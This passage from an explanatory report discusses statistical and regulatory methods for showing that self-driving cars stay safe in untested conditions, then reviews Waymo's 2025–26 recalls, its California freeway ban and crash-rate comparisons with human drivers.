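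The ranking argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that doesn't change when they are reordered. If the 99 errors come from junctions with cautious drivers and the next error comes from a junction with aggressive drivers, that error is more likely to be large than the ranking implies.

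Changing the policy can also invalidate the limit, even at the same junction. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a threshold measured under one policy is valid only for that policy, because a different policy leads to different situations. This is a problem for the experience filter, because its policy for an unseen junction is new and has no recorded errors.

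PAC-Bayes bounds also assume that new conditions come from the same distribution as the training conditions. If developers pick junctions at random from a town and train on half of them, the bound covers average performance on the other half, but not performance in another town or in the same town under snow.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Some guarantees still hold if the new conditions differ from the old ones by a limited amount. One way to measure the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for software that solves optimisation problems, that a shift of at most ρ lowers a conformal guarantee by at most ρ. The same reasoning applies to driving. After a shift of 0.01, a 95% guarantee falls only to 94%, but a limit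 of one crash in 10,000 runs rises to 1.01%, about a hundred times higher, because the shifted 1% of runs might all end in crashes.

Majumdar and colleagues extend their guarantee to new conditions by assuming a limit on the KL divergence between the distributions of new and old environments. They trained a robot mainly among narrow cylinders and tested it where wider ones were more common, with an average radius 11 centimetres larger. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% without a shift and 80.3% with one. The robot actually succeeded in about 91.8% of the shifted environments, so most of the drop in the guarantee came from the worst case it has to cover. By their formula, even unlimited training environments could not raise the guarantee under this shift above about 83%.

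They could calculate the size of the shift because they wrote the rules for generating both sets of obstacles. Nobody has such rules for the traffic in a new city. If the new conditions include something that had zero probability in training, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Developers can also reweight their data to match new conditions. If aggressive drivers make up 10% of the recorded encounters but 40% of those at the new junction, each recorded encounter with one counts four times, and each of the others counts two thirds. A thousand reweighted encounters provide about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. Reweighting can't make up for a kind of driver missing from the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the ratios needed for reweighting are hard to calculate when the data have many dimensions. The paper's method starts from a policy already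 known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. This controls the shift that the new policy causes, but not a shift in the weather or traffic.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* adds a margin to the error threshold when the policy changes. If the new policy can increase the error by at most 0.6 metres, the threshold in the example rises from 1.8 to 2.4 metres. Developers need a proven limit on the increase in error, which may be hard to get when other drivers react to the car.

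### Searching for rare crashes in simulation

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by simulating dangerous events more often than they happen and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one oncoming driver in 1,000 fails to brake, and the car crashes in a tenth of these encounters, so the true rate is one in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 encounters would produce about one crash, too few for a reliable estimate. If developers make half of the simulated drivers fail to brake, they get about 500 crashes. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about five million encounters for the same precision.

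The calculated error of 4% can be misleading because the estimate assumes that one driver in 1,000 fails to brake. If the rate at the new junction is one in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, but the calculated error is still 4%.

Adaptive stress testing replaces random sampling with a search. The search software controls the other vehicles and the sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses, so it learns to find the most probable ways for the car to crash. Developers can then fix those weaknesses. Finding no crash doesn't put an upper limit on the crash rate, since the search may have missed one.

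Neither method can find a crash that the simulator cannot produce, such as a skid on a wet road if the simulated rain doesn't reduce grip. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal to amend the UN rules on automated driving so that manufacturers must document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

### Arguing from tested to untested conditions

Since no set of tests covers every condition, developers increasingly write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. To extend the argument to untested conditions, they usually start by dividing the operational design domain into features and showing that the tests include each feature and many combinations of features.

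Tests that cover every pair of features can still miss combinations of three. Nine of the 18 kinds of junction are enough to cover every pair, and the example junction, with its blocked view, medium traffic and aggressive drivers, may not be among them. One test can combine a blocked view with medium traffic, another a blocked view with aggressive drivers, and a third medium traffic with aggressive drivers. Anyone relying on these tests still has to show that nothing new happens when all three occur together.

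ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a working camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The unknown unsafe scenarios are the most troublesome. Testing and road experience reveal some of them, which developers can then remove by improving the design or restricting the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. Others will always stay unknown, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

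A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next hazard a fleet meets will be of a kind it has never recorded. If the fleet has recorded 10,000 hazards, and 40 kinds of hazard appear exactly once, that chance is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same mix of conditions, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kind will be.

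UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case should address but sets no driving test or pass mark. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold in use. If a car relies on most drivers yielding when it edges forward, one indicator could be how often they yield.

### What regulators require in late 2026

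The UN forum's vote on 24 June 2026 produced two versions of the same rules. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), they are now UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. No. 185 is binding in the countries that apply it, while each country decides whether to adopt No. 26. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

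Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarised the drafts shortly before the vote. Under the drafts, manufacturers must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. After approval, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles in use and report significant safety events. This approach allows evidence about untested conditions, but only monitoring of vehicles already on the road can find a hazard that neither the manufacturer nor the auditor foresaw.

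Non-binding guidance on how to apply the rules is due for final approval in 2027. An April proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would change a phrase about safety cases, “no new behaviours or traffic flows”. It would replace “traffic flows” with traffic density and types of dynamic element, which are more specific and easier to check.

China published its first mandatory standard for highly automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. IGARR's *China* (2026) reports that the standard combines a safety case assessment with conformity tests. Some local rules address particular conditions. For example, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that legislation in Chongqing, in force since 1 November, covers testing on mountain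 roads.

The United States voted for the UN rules but does not have to adopt them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began work on its own performance requirements in March 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that such a standard needs objective requirements and test procedures. A fixed procedure is easier to enforce than a safety case, but it can cover only the conditions its designers chose. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would require a safety case. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) still described the Act as the leading bill on autonomous vehicles, but the responsible House committee had left major autonomous vehicle provisions out of a wider vehicle bill.

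NHTSA already grants permission in stages for some vehicles that need an exemption from design standards, such as those without a steering wheel. The manufacturer starts with limited operations, and the agency can allow more as the system develops. This lets the manufacturer collect evidence in a new condition before many vehicles depend on it.

### A safety case for a borrowed policy

A safety case for the experience filter would first have to show that the description of a junction includes everything that matters. Developers can check this by comparing junctions with identical descriptions. If drivers yield 70% of the time at one and 40% at another, and chance cannot explain the difference, the description is missing a feature. This check can find only missing features that vary among the junctions already driven.

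The developers would then have to show that borrowing works over the distances at which the car will use it. They could leave out whole groups of junctions, as in the tests of different kinds of novelty, and record how the crash rate changes with distance to the nearest remaining junction. The car should borrow only within the distances tested. Smoothness bounds can support this argument only if the developers have evidence for the constant they assume.

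The case must also cover junctions where the car should not borrow a policy. Suppose one junction in 100 is too different from anything in the store, the alarm misses 10% of these, and the borrowed policy crashes in 1% of its turns there. The car would then crash in this way once in 100,000 turns (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01).

Showing such a low rate directly would take about 300,000 clean runs. Testing the parts separately takes far fewer, because 30 unfamiliar junctions without a missed alarm support the 10% figure, and 300 clean turns support the 1% figure.

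The multiplication is valid only if the policy crashes no more often at junctions the alarm misses than at other unfamiliar ones. A feature absent from the description, such as low sun, could both prevent the alarm and cause the crash. If every missed junction led to a crash, the rate would be one in 1,000. Developers therefore need to measure the crash rate at the missed junctions and test what the car does after an alarm.

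Finally, the tests have to be run on the policy that the car is using. Each new drive added to the store changes the blend and therefore the policy, so earlier results no longer strictly apply. Developers could keep the store fixed between software releases and repeat the tests before each release.

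## What have robotaxi operators met in new cities and weather?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most detailed public record of driving in new conditions with nobody at the wheel. On city streets, its cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But in 2026 they drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes, and in November California barred them from its freeways.

### Preparing for winter

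Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps for extending the system to snow:

1. Collect experience. Waymo's cars drove tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
2. Build on the existing models. Engineers add inputs and train the software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road. When the system detects low traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking.
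3. Check the result on public roads, on closed courses where the cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation.
4. Open the service, with rules about the local conditions in which the cars may operate.

Each car also shares its weather data with the rest of the fleet in that city, so perhaps only the first car to reach an icy street would encounter the ice without warning.

Waymo tested in snow in six places in the winter of 2025–26. Hunt (2026) reported for PhillyVoice that the Philadelphia footage showed a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while the cars met tougher conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. A specialist still sat at the wheel in Philadelphia. Besides driving on snow, Waymo had to learn how each city closes and maintains its roads after a snowfall, and where to let passengers out when a snowbank blocks the kerb.

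Waymo began opening its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The winter now starting is Denver's first since that opening.

### Making variants of recorded streets

Waymo also simulates conditions that its cars have rarely or never met. It uses a generative world model, a network that generates the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) that a car would record as it moved through a scene. Waymo built this model on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind had trained on a very large collection of videos, so Waymo's model can draw on scenes that no Waymo car has recorded (Waymo, 2026).

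Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's own actions, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road layout, traffic signals and other road users. They can also type an instruction that turns a sunny recording into a snowy one, or noon into night.

Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never captured what it would see there. Waymo's world model is more flexible because it fills these gaps with plausible content. However, Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how well driving in the generated scenes matches real driving, for example in how much grip the tyres have on snow.

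### How much of this is comparison with past conditions?

Waymo adapts to new conditions mostly through new training. It gathers data in the new condition, develops its existing models further and tests the result. Waymo does not mention blending stored policies or searching through past drives in its account of this process.

Some parts resemble the methods that compare conditions explicitly. Classifying the surface as snow, slush, ice or normal road matches the present road to a known category, and adjusting to the measured traction is a form of online adaptation. The world model relates new conditions to old ones before the drive, for example by producing a snowy variant of a recorded street in which only the weather changes.

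People also judge similarity when they decide where to expand. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas where it already ran without drivers (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A neighbouring district usually has the same weather, laws and driving habits as the streets where the cars already drive, so expanding into it is a much smaller change than operating in Denver for a first winter.

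### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. The incident happened in San Antonio and nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026).

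Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the filing on 6 May. The April restrictions had apparently not kept the cars away from every flood. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

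The recall covered both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, although the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* describes the sixth as an attempt to fix such faults.

Waymo had simulated a flood beforehand, a cul-de-sac under standing water that it included in its February announcement of the world model. But cars enter a cul-de-sac slowly, and the defect concerned faster roads. Engineers who can simulate a condition may still not test the version of it that causes trouble.

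### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Before the launch, one of its software directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, where crashes are also more severe (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

New cities and weather both caused problems for robotaxi operators within a year. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority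 to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The Los Angeles Times also attributed the May suspension to flooded roads, but Waymo's filing mentions only construction, and CBS News reports the flooding pause separately.

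On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, though it continued testing with specialists at the wheel. It said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

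The department noted that the Burlingame incident happened despite the earlier corrections. To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). As of 17 November, Waymo had not said how long the suspension would last. The public record does not show whether the June software failed on the kind of closure it was meant to handle or on a new variation.

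### School buses and a blackout

Some failures involved familiar conditions. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles over their behaviour near school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes moved on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software evidently responded to the bus but did not keep the car waiting as long as the law required.

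That month, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that many Waymo cars stood still and waited for remote staff, who could not keep up with the requests, although the cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. The cars made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, totalling at least 53 hours. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

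The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that, as Waymo expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle. According to GSMinfo, police in Austin described cars that failed to recognise funeral processions or drove into areas officers had closed.

Waymo has not disclosed exactly what its training data contained, so the second column below is an inference.

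| Event | What was probably new | Did the software recognise the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Deep water combined with a higher speed | Yes, but the car only slowed down |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April | Familiar kinds of sign on a new type of road | No |
| Lane closures in the Bay Area, May | Cones combined with other freeway hazards | Possibly in some cases, but with too low a priority |
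| Construction zone near Burlingame, November | Unclear, since similar events had occurred in May | Not public |
| Highway patrol slowing traffic, November | Possibly a police manoeuvre absent from training | Not public |
| School buses, 2025 | Probably little | Yes, but the car moved on too early |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Far more dark signals at once than usual | Yes, but too many cars needed help |

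Better detection of unfamiliar scenes would probably have helped in Phoenix. It would have helped less with the flood, the school buses or the blackout, where the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is not enough if the car then drives into deep water. Stopping to request help works when one car needs it, but not when hundreds of requests arrive at once.

### Crash rates on city streets

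The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It uses the crash reports that companies had to send to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024.

Companies had to report even trivial contact, but human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. After removing duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, they had 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies. They judged 159 of these possibly reportable, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

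The comparison is between Waymo's crashes per million miles and the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
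| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The human total depends mostly on where people drive, not on where Waymo does, but weighting each city by Waymo's own mileage gives a similar reduction of about 67%.

Early crash data from a new city are too sparse to show whether robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. In Austin, two crashes in about 560,000 miles are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and, by its own figures, had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. Waymo left Atlanta out of its comparison at the end of 2025 because it had driven too few miles there, and included it six months later.

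In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison with human drivers covering 56.7 million miles, the most recent peer-reviewed one the company lists. It divides crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

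Good records for other operators are scarce because companies do not have to publish their mileage. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 41 possibly reportable crashes without a driver in the data that Teoh and colleagues used, nearly all of them in 2023. Without its mileage, nobody can calculate a comparable rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. This rare sequence of events helped end the programme.

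### Adjusting for local conditions

The result depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a comparison of crashes per mile also has to match the geography and operating conditions.

The clearest example is San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises its rate by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts generally have more crashes. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because a quiet suburb is a poor comparison for a taxi that works downtown, but it has a large effect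 on the result. Waymo's cars come out 90% better than human drivers in its own figures and 76% better in those of Teoh and colleagues.

Neither comparison adjusts for the weather on each trip. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and the researchers could not calculate crash rates by weather because they had no mileage broken down that way. Waymo says its crash data include no appreciable snowfall.

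The snow trials cover too few miles to fill that gap. A car with the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would still have about an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Tens of thousands of miles provide useful training data, but almost no evidence about whether the cars have fewer injury crashes in snow than people do. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

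### Why low crash rates and repeated failures can both be true

The freeway failures could not have affected these crash rates, because both comparisons leave out freeways. Even on city streets, Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so driving through a construction zone and narrowly missing a worker would not count.

Rare dangers also barely change an average, as in the example of the one junction in 1,000. If one mile in 10,000 were driven in an unfamiliar condition where the injury crash rate was 100 times Waymo's usual 0.67 per million miles, the overall rate would rise only to about 0.68. But in that condition, the car's injury crash rate would be about 18 times the average human driver's overall rate.

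A growing fleet meets rare conditions often. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up about nine times. The number of failures can therefore rise while the rate per mile falls. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per mile is falling.

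Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April, seven did so in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three did so near Burlingame on 5 November. Unlike one person's misreading of a road sign, a gap in shared software can affect every car that reaches the same place until someone closes the road to the fleet or changes the software. To judge how well the cars handle construction zones, regulators would need to know how many zones they passed correctly and how many they entered by mistake, and neither crash comparison includes those numbers.
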